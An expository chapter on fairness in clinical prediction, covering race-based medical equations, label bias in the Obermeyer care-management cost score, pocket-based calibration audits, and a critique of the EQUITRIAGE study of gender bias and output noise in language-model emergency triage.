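This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The utilities come from medical bills, and the main cost of a missed infection is a second emergency visit at $900. They leave out the discomfort of a catheter and the risk of kidney scarring. The probabilities come from UTICalc's own predictions, so a version that understated Black children's risk would make those children's prospects look better than they were.

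The calculation therefore depends on calibration. Anderson and colleagues measured it with expected calibration error, the average difference between predicted and observed risk across bands of scores, and compared this error between Black and other children. After they recalibrated both versions, expected utility still differed by only 0.0004. However, expected calibration error in its usual form ignores direction, so a score that overstates risk in one group and understates it by the same amount in another has the same error in both.

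The paper's statistical results are also hard to reconcile. The difference in expected utility between Black and other children, which slightly favoured Black children, fell from 0.015 to 0.007. This change is about three times its reported standard deviation, yet the paper reports it as insignificant, with a p-value of 0.44. The change in the sensitivity gap is only twice its standard deviation but has a p-value below 0.0001. The data therefore do not clearly show that fairness improved in sensitivity but not in expected utility.

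### The dispute over using race

Critics fear that race-based equations carry past injustice into present care. An article in Pharmacy Times (2026) traces the race correction in lung tests to the 1840s, when the physician Samuel Cartwright used a breathing test to argue that Black people had inherently lower lung capacity.

Kidney tests are a more recent example. Doctors estimate the kidneys' filtration rate (eGFR) from the blood level of creatinine, a by-product of muscle breakdown. They used to adjust the estimate for Black patients, which made those patients' kidneys appear healthier and could delay a transplant. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a physician, attributes the adjustment to racist assumptions about muscle mass. After a group of Philadelphia-area health systems adopted an equation without race, 721 patients moved onto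 or up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*.

Race is also a crude variable. Smith asks how a calculator should treat a child with one Black and one non-Black parent. Joseph Wright, a paediatrician quoted in The Hospitalist, wants doctors to look for better clinical variables before they turn to race.

Defenders of using race fear that removing it will worsen predictions for the patients it is meant to help. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that removing a useful predictor harms patients whenever it changes the best treatment for them. In the invented example, treating a young patient in group A who has a 4% risk as though the risk were 5.2% does not help that patient.

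*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four objections that Manski and his co-authors dispute:

- Race is a social category, not a biological one. Manski's side replies that critics have not explained why a social category cannot be a legitimate predictor.
- Nobody has established that race causes the illness. Manski replies that a prediction can be accurate without identifying a cause.
- Using race may worsen health inequities. Manski replies that choosing the best care for each patient should not produce unfairness.
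- Many people find the practice offensive. Manski knows of no research on how many Americans hold this view, and nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to avoid it.

Manski's argument is strong when the recorded outcome is accurate and treating one patient does not disadvantage another, but weaker when either condition fails. A donor kidney can go to only one patient, so a change in the equation that moves some people up the list moves others down. If the outcome data have label bias, a model that uses race can learn the bias more precisely. Coots and colleagues warn that using race may then worsen statistical bias.

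Label bias can be hard to rule out, as with urinary infections. If doctors test Black children less often, these children's records may show fewer infections even if their real risk is the same. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* found that Black children were tested less often, but that 2.4% of those tested had an infection, compared with 3.3% of the white children tested. Less testing was not associated with more missed diagnoses. These findings suggest that the difference in risk is at least partly real, but they do not show that race is the best way to predict risk.

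Khor and colleagues also cite studies in which removing race from the kidney equation made it underestimate filtration rates more in Black people than in white people. They describe the wider dispute as a choice between giving the same care to people with similar clinical characteristics and giving more resources to disadvantaged groups to close the gap in outcomes. Other variables can sometimes replace race without loss of accuracy, which would satisfy both sides. UTICalc's developers reported such a result, but the extra variables in the diabetes study did not achieve this.

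### Where medical societies stood in late 2026

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, reported that a growing number of US medical specialties and institutions had abandoned equations that use race.

The American Heart Association had recommended PREVENT, and several other societies had taken formal steps. The American Academy of Pediatrics had retired its guideline on urinary infections, according to its policy statement *Eliminating Race-Based Medicine*. The American Medical Association reports that the American Academy of Family Physicians had adopted a policy against using race as a proxy for biology or genetics.

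Practice was less uniform than policy. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported in October that health systems had adopted the race-free 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free kidney estimates for medication decisions.

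## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Leaving race out of a risk score does not prevent racial bias if the score predicts the wrong outcome. For example, US health systems used a widely studied commercial score to choose patients for extra care. The score did not use race and predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). This is label bias, which Chouldechova's theorem does not cover.

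### Who got extra care

The health system used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are limited because they are expensive, and a high score improves a patient's chance of getting one. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

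The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It sent information about patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

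The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. It counted each calendar year of a patient's records separately, which gave about 100,000 patient-years.

### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

Obermeyer and colleagues plotted the score against the cost of each patient's care and the patient's number of active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. Neither is a yes-or-no outcome, so they compared the average outcomes of Black and white patients at each score, which is the equivalent of sufficiency for a quantity.

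| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

On the cost plot, the lines for the two groups almost coincide, because Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than white patients with similar scores. The lines are clearly separated on the illness plot, and at the cutoff for automatic enrolment Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

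A count of conditions depends partly on which ones doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. The researchers estimate that the difference in blood sugar control alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

### How lower spending became a lower score

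The designers had trained the score to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more, the programme was partly meant to save money, and other developers did the same.

However, the cost of a patient's care depends on how much care they get as well as on how ill they are. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than for white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish why, but they suggest that poverty can make it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may also reduce care.

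A similar pattern appears in national survey data. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found that among the most expensive tenth of patients, Black patients were in worse health than white patients.

An invented example shows how the difference in spending affects enrolment. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients and the same amount of illness, but insurers spend $2,000 a year per condition in A and $1,500 in B. A score predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and a programme enrols everyone with a score of $6,000 or more.

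| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Cost and score in A | Cost and score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 300 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 120 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 80 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

The programme enrols 200 patients from A but only 80 from B, because patients reach the cutoff at three conditions in A and four in B. If everyone with at least three conditions needs the programme, the false negative rate is zero in A and 60% in B.

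More generally, if insurers spend k_g per condition in group g and the score s is calibrated for cost, then

average number of conditions at score s in group g = s / k_g.

At any given score, patients in B therefore have a third more conditions than patients in A (2,000 / 1,500 ≈ 1.33). Predicting cost more accurately cannot remove this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

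### Why an audit against cost cannot find the error

An auditor who has only the scores, the costs and each patient's group cannot tell whether patients in B are missing out on care. The same data could have come from a hospital where spending matches need equally well in both groups and B's patients are healthier. Any statistic calculated from the data, whether it measures calibration, error rates or net benefit, would be the same in both cases, and more data of the same kind would not help. The auditor needs separate information about how ill the patients are, just as an audit of COMPAS would need information about offences that did not lead to an arrest.

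Equal base rates of real need would not remove the error either. In the example, 20% of each group have at least three conditions, so real need is equally common in both. The recorded base rates differ because 20% of A but only 8% of B cost $6,000 or more. An auditor might wrongly conclude from them that B needs less care.

If 200 of B's patients had four conditions, the recorded base rates would also be equal, with 20% of each group costing $6,000 or more. Because the score predicts cost perfectly, the flag would have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and FNR in both groups when judged against cost. Both exceptions to Chouldechova's theorem, equal base rates and perfect prediction, would apply. Still, everyone enrolled from B would have four conditions, while most patients enrolled from A would have three.

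The hospital's data were close to this. On average, Black patients cost 12% more than white patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540) but had 58% more chronic conditions (1.90 compared with 1.20). Cost alone would have made the two groups' needs look similar.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, use the rest of the patients' records to look for a poorly chosen outcome to predict. Their method, AEquity, estimates how many records a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group of high-risk patients. If the outcome means the same thing for both groups, the two numbers should be similar. In a sample of 1,024 patients from Obermeyer and colleagues' released data, the numbers differed significantly when high risk meant high cost, but not when it meant many chronic conditions. A difference is a reason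 to investigate but does not prove label bias, because two groups with equal needs may have different illnesses.

### What happened when the outcome changed

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how the bias affected enrolment. They compared white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and replaced the white patient with the Black patient whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

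These figures are often misreported as the effect of predicting illness instead of cost, for example in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026). The 46.5% came from a simulation, not a new score. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a score can only predict, and it swapped patients in one direction only.

To test how the choice of outcome affects predictions, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three left out race and differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

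| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients. The selected patients then accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness among its patients. A health system that mainly wants to prevent emergencies might reasonably prefer the model that predicts avoidable costs.

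The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then retrained the score to predict an index that combined cost with health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, with the score's inputs unchanged.

Doctors' judgement did much less to correct the problem. The hospital enrolled patients in 1.3% of patient-years, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If patients had been chosen at random, with the same enrolment rate at each score, 18.3% would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is not statistically significant (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions at each score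 would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

### More predictors can make label bias worse

A hospital may be unable to change the outcome its score predicts because it has no good record of need. It can still sometimes improve the score by removing predictors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this helps.

Let Y be the real need and Y′ the recorded outcome. A simple model predicts Y′ from variables X, and a complex model, f, also uses extra variables Z. Their theorem implies that adding Z changes the mean squared error in predicting real need by

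E[Var(f | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(f, Y | X)].

The first term, which is never negative, measures how far the extra variables spread out the scores of patients with the same X. The covariance in the second term measures whether the patients with higher scores have greater need. If it is zero or negative, the extra variables make predictions of need worse, even though they improve predictions of the recorded outcome. If there is no label bias, the covariance equals the variance in the first term, so extra variables can only help.

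Past spending may be a harmful variable of this kind. If two patients have the same illnesses, the one who cost more last year will probably cost more next year, perhaps only because that patient has better access to care.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on synthetic records, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of real ones to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 variables, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. However many places the programme had, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

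Adding race as a predictor does not fix a poorly chosen outcome variable either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. When cases found by blood tests were also counted, the model understated risk in every group, and most of all in Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. One likely reason is that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. Doctors who relied on the model would screen too few of the patients who most needed a test.

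### Finding pockets of error without using race

Even with a better outcome measure, an auditor still has to find out which patients the score gets wrong. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the care-management score using 48,784 patient-years of the synthetic data. Since the score predicts cost, they first converted it into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They then looked for "pockets", groups of similar patients whose predictions were too high or too low on average.

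Their main method works as follows:

1. They divide the data at random into three parts. One is for fitting the predictions, one for finding the pockets and one for measuring the errors, so that no pocket is tested on the data that suggested it.
2. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the number of chronic conditions from 148 facts about the patient's previous year. Race and sex are not among them. Each tree asks a series of questions and sorts patients into end groups called leaves.
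3. They measure the similarity of two patients by counting the trees in which both land in the same leaf. The trees mostly ask about things that help predict illness, so irrelevant differences between patients have little effect.
4. They link each patient to the most similar others and use an algorithm to divide the resulting network into closely connected pockets.
5. They assign the patients in the last part of the data to these pockets and calculate the average error in each. Only then do they compare the errors of Black and white patients.

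With f(X) for the predicted number of conditions, Y for the actual number and C for the pocket, the average error in pocket c is

μ_c = E[f(X) − Y | C = c].

A negative value means the score understates illness. The racial gap in a pocket is the error among Black patients minus the error among white patients. A second set of pockets, based on a linear model, detects errors that vary with a single strong predictor.

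Modenesi and colleagues found no detectable overall error, with an average of 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But their conversion matched scores to observed illness in another part of the same data, which made it almost certain that the overall error would be small.

The errors within pockets were much larger. One pocket, with about a third of all patient-years, contained patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and the score understated their illness by 0.78 conditions. It overstated illness by 0.19 to 0.72 conditions in the other four pockets. The linear method also picked out the sickest 3%, who averaged 7.7 conditions, while the score predicted 4.3.

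Any imprecise score would produce some of this pattern. For example, predicting 1.36 conditions for everyone would also give no overall error while understating illness in the sickest patients. But the error differed between Black and white patients. The high-blood-pressure subgroup contained 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white ones. Even within that subgroup, the score understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'.

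The racial gap across the whole sample was 0.65 conditions, so a simple comparison of Black and white patients would have found it. Black patients' concentration in the high-blood-pressure pocket accounts for about 0.2 of that gap, by a rough calculation that treats the four healthier pockets as one. The rest comes from gaps within pockets. The pockets are broad, so Black patients may also be sicker than white patients in the same pocket in ways that the score misses.

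Modenesi and colleagues also used the same variables to train one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model had no detectable error or racial gap in any pocket, though a racial gap of 0.13 conditions remained overall. The cost model overstated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, a further problem that an audit of race alone would have missed.

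These results come from synthetic records, not the original patients. They also depend on the recorded number of chronic conditions, and Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias in the outcome it uses. Black patients in the original study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, despite being sicker. If doctors therefore missed more of Black patients' illnesses, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

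The method needs a lot of data when the outcome is rare. Modenesi and colleagues also applied it to APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, using 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals. The score predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, but 8.1% did. Much of the error was in a low-risk pocket containing half of the stays, where the score predicted a death rate of 5.4% and the actual rate was 2.4%. The researchers found no gap between Black and white patients, but had enough data to compare them in only two pockets. They could not compare Hispanic and white patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from too few hospitals.

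## EQUITRIAGE: gender swaps in emergency triage by language models

Audits of the care-management score could compare Black and white patients only as groups. With a language model, an auditor can also change one detail in a patient's description and run the model again. Young and Matthews did this with gender in their EQUITRIAGE audit of May 2026. One of the five models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave the less urgent level to the female version of a patient about twice as often as to the male version. Yet at each level the model assigned, the hospital had admitted almost equal shares of women and men. Young and Matthews call this combination a Chouldechova dissociation. The finding of asymmetry is sound, but the almost equal admission rates show much less, because the audit's design probably guaranteed them.

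### The triage scale, the patients and the prompts

In most US emergency departments, a nurse gives each arriving patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The table condenses the definitions that Zhang (2026) gave to a language model in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*.

| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a doctor immediately, for example because they are unresponsive or have no pulse |
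| 2 | High-risk situation, new confusion, severe pain or unstable vital signs |
| 3 | Stable, but needs two or more resources, such as blood tests, a scan or intravenous fluids |
| 4 | Needs one resource |
| 5 | Needs none |

Young and Matthews sampled 9,368 stays from 407,428 adult emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019, balancing the sample across the five triage levels and eight types of complaint. They turned each stay into a short description with the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, pain rating and medications. They also added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race, because the records contain no names.

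EQUITRIAGE pairs 9,346 of these stays with a second version that has the opposite gender and a new name typical of the same race. The other 22 involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate trouble, where a swap would make no sense. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, becomes DeShawn, a man with the same age, symptoms and vital signs. Both records list a blood pressure of 211/10, almost certainly a recording error.

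Five models rated every description under four prompts:

- The baseline prompt told the model to act as an experienced triage nurse and to give a level with a brief reason.
- The chain-of-thought prompt asked it to reason step by step before choosing a level.
- The debiased prompt told it to use only clinical signs and to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- The blind condition used the baseline prompt but removed the name, age and gender from the description.

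This produced 374,275 usable answers. Young and Matthews set every model's temperature to zero, which should make it always output the most probable next word.

None of the models matched the nurses closely. Under the baseline prompt, they gave the same level as the nurse for 35% to 44% of patients, and were within one level for 83% to 93%. The models rarely used level 1. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate model, assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients the nurses had assigned to level 1.

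These descriptions also leave out much of what a nurse sees, such as how ill a patient looks and whether they can walk. The sample has a much higher share of severe cases than a real emergency department, with 16.8% of patients at level 1, compared with 5.9% of all the stays. The flip rates therefore do not estimate how often a hospital using one of these models would treat a woman differently from a man.

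### Two models with an asymmetry against women

A flip is a pair whose two versions got different levels. An F/M ratio above 1 means more flips went against the female version.

| Model, baseline prompt | Flip rate | F/M ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 1.90 to 2.44 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.52 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.98 to 1.27 |
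| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.82 to 1.03 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.98 |

DeepSeek and Gemini disadvantaged the female version more often, and Nemotron slightly disadvantaged the male version. The intervals for the other two models include 1, so their flips show no clear direction.

For DeepSeek and Gemini, the asymmetry was greatest for chest pain. DeepSeek changed its answer in 101 chest pain pairs, with 91 changes going against the female version and 10 against the male, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.8. Young and Matthews had also expected a large asymmetry for psychiatric complaints, but the ratios were only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini.

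The chest pain result resembles a known problem in human care, where women with heart attacks and related conditions wait longer for evaluation than men. But the age pattern differs. Among hospitalised heart attack patients, women's excess risk of death is greatest in the young, whereas Gemini's F/M ratio rose from 0.91 at ages 18 to 44 to 2.13 at 65 or over. Not every model follows this pattern. Wong (2026) found in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* that newer models referred young women to emergency care less often for identical neurological symptoms.

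DeepSeek's ratio also varied by race, from 1.92 for Black patients to 2.79 for Hispanic patients. This difference may be due to chance. If Hispanic patients were as common in the sample as in the hospital's records, their ratio is based on only about 100 flips.

The patient given the less urgent level in a flip may have been rated correctly. Suppose that men with chest pain are more likely to need admission than women of the same age with the same vital signs. A model whose levels meant the same for both sexes would have to rate some men as more urgent, just as a risk score may have to use race to be calibrated within groups. Young and Matthews describe the flips as disagreements rather than harm because nobody knows which of the two levels was right.

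### Equal admission rates at each level

To check whether the levels meant the same for women and men, Young and Matthews looked up what had happened to the patient behind each description. They counted admission, transfer to another hospital and death in the emergency department as one outcome, which they call admission. For each level a model assigned, they compared the share of female descriptions with this outcome to the share of male descriptions, which is a check of sufficiency.

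| Level assigned by DeepSeek | Admitted, female | Admitted, male |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 58% | 57% |
| 3 | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

The largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points (0.013) for both DeepSeek and Gemini, 2.0 for Nemotron, 2.5 for GPT-4.1-Nano and 2.6 for Mistral. All five models stayed within the 3-point limit that Young and Matthews had set in advance.

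EQUITRIAGE calls DeepSeek's result "Chouldechova-style" to mark a family of similar findings, "not to claim a one-to-one match to her theorem". It concludes that a hospital that audited only calibration would miss DeepSeek's asymmetry.

### Why the admission check could hardly fail

The conclusion is correct, but the audit's design provides a simpler explanation than a conflict between two kinds of fairness. Young and Matthews do not discuss this explanation, which depends on how they counted patients.

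EQUITRIAGE reports linking each "vignette" to its hospital stay and comparing female with male vignettes, and elsewhere it uses that word for all 18,714 descriptions, including the swapped ones. The blinded results also suggest that the comparison counted both the original and swapped versions. In four of the five models, the share of blinded descriptions at level 1 or 2 differed between the sexes by 0.2 points or less. Separate groups of several thousand real women and men would usually differ by more than that by chance alone.

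If both versions count, every stay appears once with a female patient and once with a male patient, with the same outcome each time, so the two groups have the same base rate. Chouldechova's theorem rules out having both equal error rates and equal positive predictive value (PPV) only when base rates differ, so it does not apply to this comparison.

The admission rates will also be close whether or not the model favours men. An invented example shows why, using 1,000 stays, a flip rate of 12%, an F/M ratio of 2.16, and two levels ("urgent" and "less urgent") instead of five.

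| Model's ratings | Stays | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions urgent | 500 | 285 (57%) |
| Both versions less urgent | 380 | 163 (43%) |
| Only the female version less urgent | 82 | 41 (50%) |
| Only the male version less urgent | 38 | 19 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 508 (51%) |

The model rates both versions as urgent in 500 pairs, only the female version in 38, and only the male version in 82. In total, it rates 538 female versions and 582 male versions as urgent.

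| | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 538 | 582 |
| Admitted, among those rated urgent | 304 (56.5%) | 326 (56.0%) |
| Rated less urgent | 462 | 418 |
| Admitted, among those rated less urgent | 204 (44.2%) | 182 (43.5%) |

The model disadvantages women more than twice as often as men, yet the admission rates differ by less than one point. Most of the patients in the two columns are the same people. Let A be the number of stays with both versions urgent and a their admission rate. Let f_F be the number in which only the female version is less urgent, f_M the number in which only the male version is, and b the admission rate in both of these sets. The gap among patients rated urgent is

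female rate − male rate = (a − b) × [f_F / (A + f_F) − f_M / (A + f_M)].

Here the gap is 0.07 × (0.141 − 0.071), or about 0.005. The first factor is small because the patients whose level flips are mostly borderline cases, who differ little from the others at that level. The second is small because most pairs do not flip.

The ratings would pass the calibration check even if all 120 flips went against women. The admission rates would then be 57.0% and 55.6% among patients rated urgent, and 44.6% and 42.9% among the rest, so both gaps would be well below 3 points.

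The gap between women and men is clearer in the error rates. In the example, the model rates 40.2% of admitted women and 35.8% of admitted men as less urgent (the false negative rate). Among patients who went home, it rates 47.6% of women and 52.0% of men as urgent (the false positive rate). With COMPAS, unequal base rates made some imbalance unavoidable for a score with equal PPV. Here the base rates are equal, so both error rates and the PPV could match, and the gap comes entirely from the model's response to gender. Young and Matthews planned to compare error rates, with the nurse's level as the correct answer, but they don't report the result in any of their tables.

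A more informative check, and one a model could fail, would use only the original descriptions and compare real women with real men, whose base rates may differ.

That check would still depend on admission being a good measure of need. Doctors decided whom to admit, and they knew the patient's gender and had probably seen the nurse's level. If they sent home women who should have stayed, a model that rated women as less urgent would fit the records well. This would be label bias, as with the care-management score. Counting both versions hides the problem, because each doctor's decision enters the female and male totals equally. Admission is also not the same as urgency, since a patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same day.

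### How many flips are noise

The swap results have a different weakness, since a model may give different answers to the same description. Young and Matthews assumed in advance that this would account for flip rates of up to 5%. They measured it only for Gemini, by submitting 500 descriptions twice, and the answers differed in two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%). They left repeats with the other four models to future work.

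The audit already contains those repeats. The two versions of a patient differ only in name and gender, so they are identical once blinding removes both, and any flips between them must be noise. Young and Matthews treat the blind condition as a way to reduce bias, but it also provides 9,346 repeated questions for each model.

| Model | Flip rate, gender shown | Flip rate, blinded | F/M ratio, blinded | 95% interval for the ratio |
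|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 | 0.71 to 2.20 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 | 0.84 to 1.04 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.04 |

All five intervals for the blinded ratio include 1, as they should if "female" and "male" are merely labels on identical texts.

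DeepSeek flipped almost as often on identical texts as on swapped ones, so its flip rate of 12.0% is weak evidence of a gender effect. Its F/M ratio is better evidence, because random flips should go against women and men about equally often. About 1,120 pairs flipped when DeepSeek could see the gender, roughly 765 against the female version and 355 against the male. If each flip had been equally likely to go either way, the difference would typically be about 33, not 410.

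Mistral shows no sign of responding to gender on either measure. Nemotron's flip rate shows no sign of it either, but its small asymmetry against men is probably not due to chance. Nemotron's blinded answers are so unstable that they differ 63.5% of the time, almost as often as two random choices among three levels would (67%).

Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano responded to the swap itself, since their flip rates were well above their noise, but this does not prove that they were responding to gender as such. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and another DeepSeek model, R1, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only reworded one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Gemini's flip rate may partly reflect similar sensitivity to wording, so its F/M ratio of 1.34 is better evidence of a response to gender.

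The blinded flip rate only approximates the noise in the unblinded descriptions. Leaving out a patient's age may make the patient harder to triage and the answers less stable, which could explain why Nemotron flipped more often when blinded. Young and Matthews also tested DeepSeek by replacing only the patient's name with another of the same gender, and 9.9% of its answers changed. Its noise on the full descriptions is therefore probably no higher than about 10%, and the gender swap may have added about two percentage points.

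### Why a model disagrees with itself

Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness, but a model's output can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a commercial service usually processes a request in a batch with those of other users. The size of the batch can change the order of the calculations, which changes the rounding errors and slightly shifts the model's probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these errors hardly affect probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise should therefore be greatest for borderline patients.

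*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured noise in language models that make a series of clinical decisions. At temperature zero, three of four models run on the researchers' own computer gave identical decisions across repeated runs, while decisions from a model on a commercial service differed in 2.3% of comparisons. At ordinary settings, the disagreement rates of six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. By comparison, the blinded flip rates of DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron are high for temperature zero, although the tasks differ and five triage levels allow more disagreement than a yes-or-no decision.

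Bellibatlu and colleagues also show why a flip rate can stay close to the noise even when a model responds to gender. Suppose the model, on each run, rates the female version as urgent with probability p_F and the male version with probability p_M.

1. The two versions get different ratings with probability

   p_F × (1 − p_M) + p_M × (1 − p_F).

2. Two runs of the same version differ with probability 2p × (1 − p). The average for the two versions is

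   p_F × (1 − p_F) + p_M × (1 − p_M).

3. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

   **extra flips = (p_F − p_M)².**

4. The share of flips against the female version minus the share against the male version is

   **p_M × (1 − p_F) − p_F × (1 − p_M) = p_M − p_F.**

If a borderline patient has a 55% chance of an urgent rating as a man and 45% as a woman, the swap raises the flip rate by only one point, from 49.5% to 50.5%. But flips against the woman exceed flips against the man by ten points. Therefore, a flip rate no higher than the noise is not evidence of fairness, and Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the flips separately.

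Young and Matthews adopted a similar view in a later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They write that an auditor must measure a model's instability before treating a difference between two versions as bias. The audit lists EQUITRIAGE's flip rates but does not reinterpret them.

### The imbalance under each prompt

Noise adds about the same number of flips in each direction, which pulls the F/M ratio towards 1. A noisy model can therefore have a ratio close to 1 and still disadvantage one sex in many pairs. Subtracting the number of flips in one direction from the number in the other largely cancels the noise. The table gives this difference per 100 pairs, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios. Positive numbers mean that the model disadvantaged women more often.

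| Model | Baseline | Chain of thought | Debiased | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +4.4 | +8.6 | +4.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | +0.5 | −3.5 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.7 in either direction at a flip rate of 12%, and about 1.6 at a flip rate of 64%.

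Under the baseline prompt, Nemotron's imbalance against men is about as large as Gemini's against women, although Nemotron's ratio (0.92) is much closer to 1 than Gemini's (1.34).

The step-by-step prompt raised the flip rate to between 47% and 64% in every model but Gemini. Young and Matthews conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to gender. But much of the increase may be noise, since a longer answer gives small variations more chances to change the result, and they did not run this prompt on blinded descriptions. For DeepSeek, however, the imbalance nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 per 100 pairs, even though the F/M ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Gemini's imbalance disappeared, but only because it put 93% of patients in level 1.

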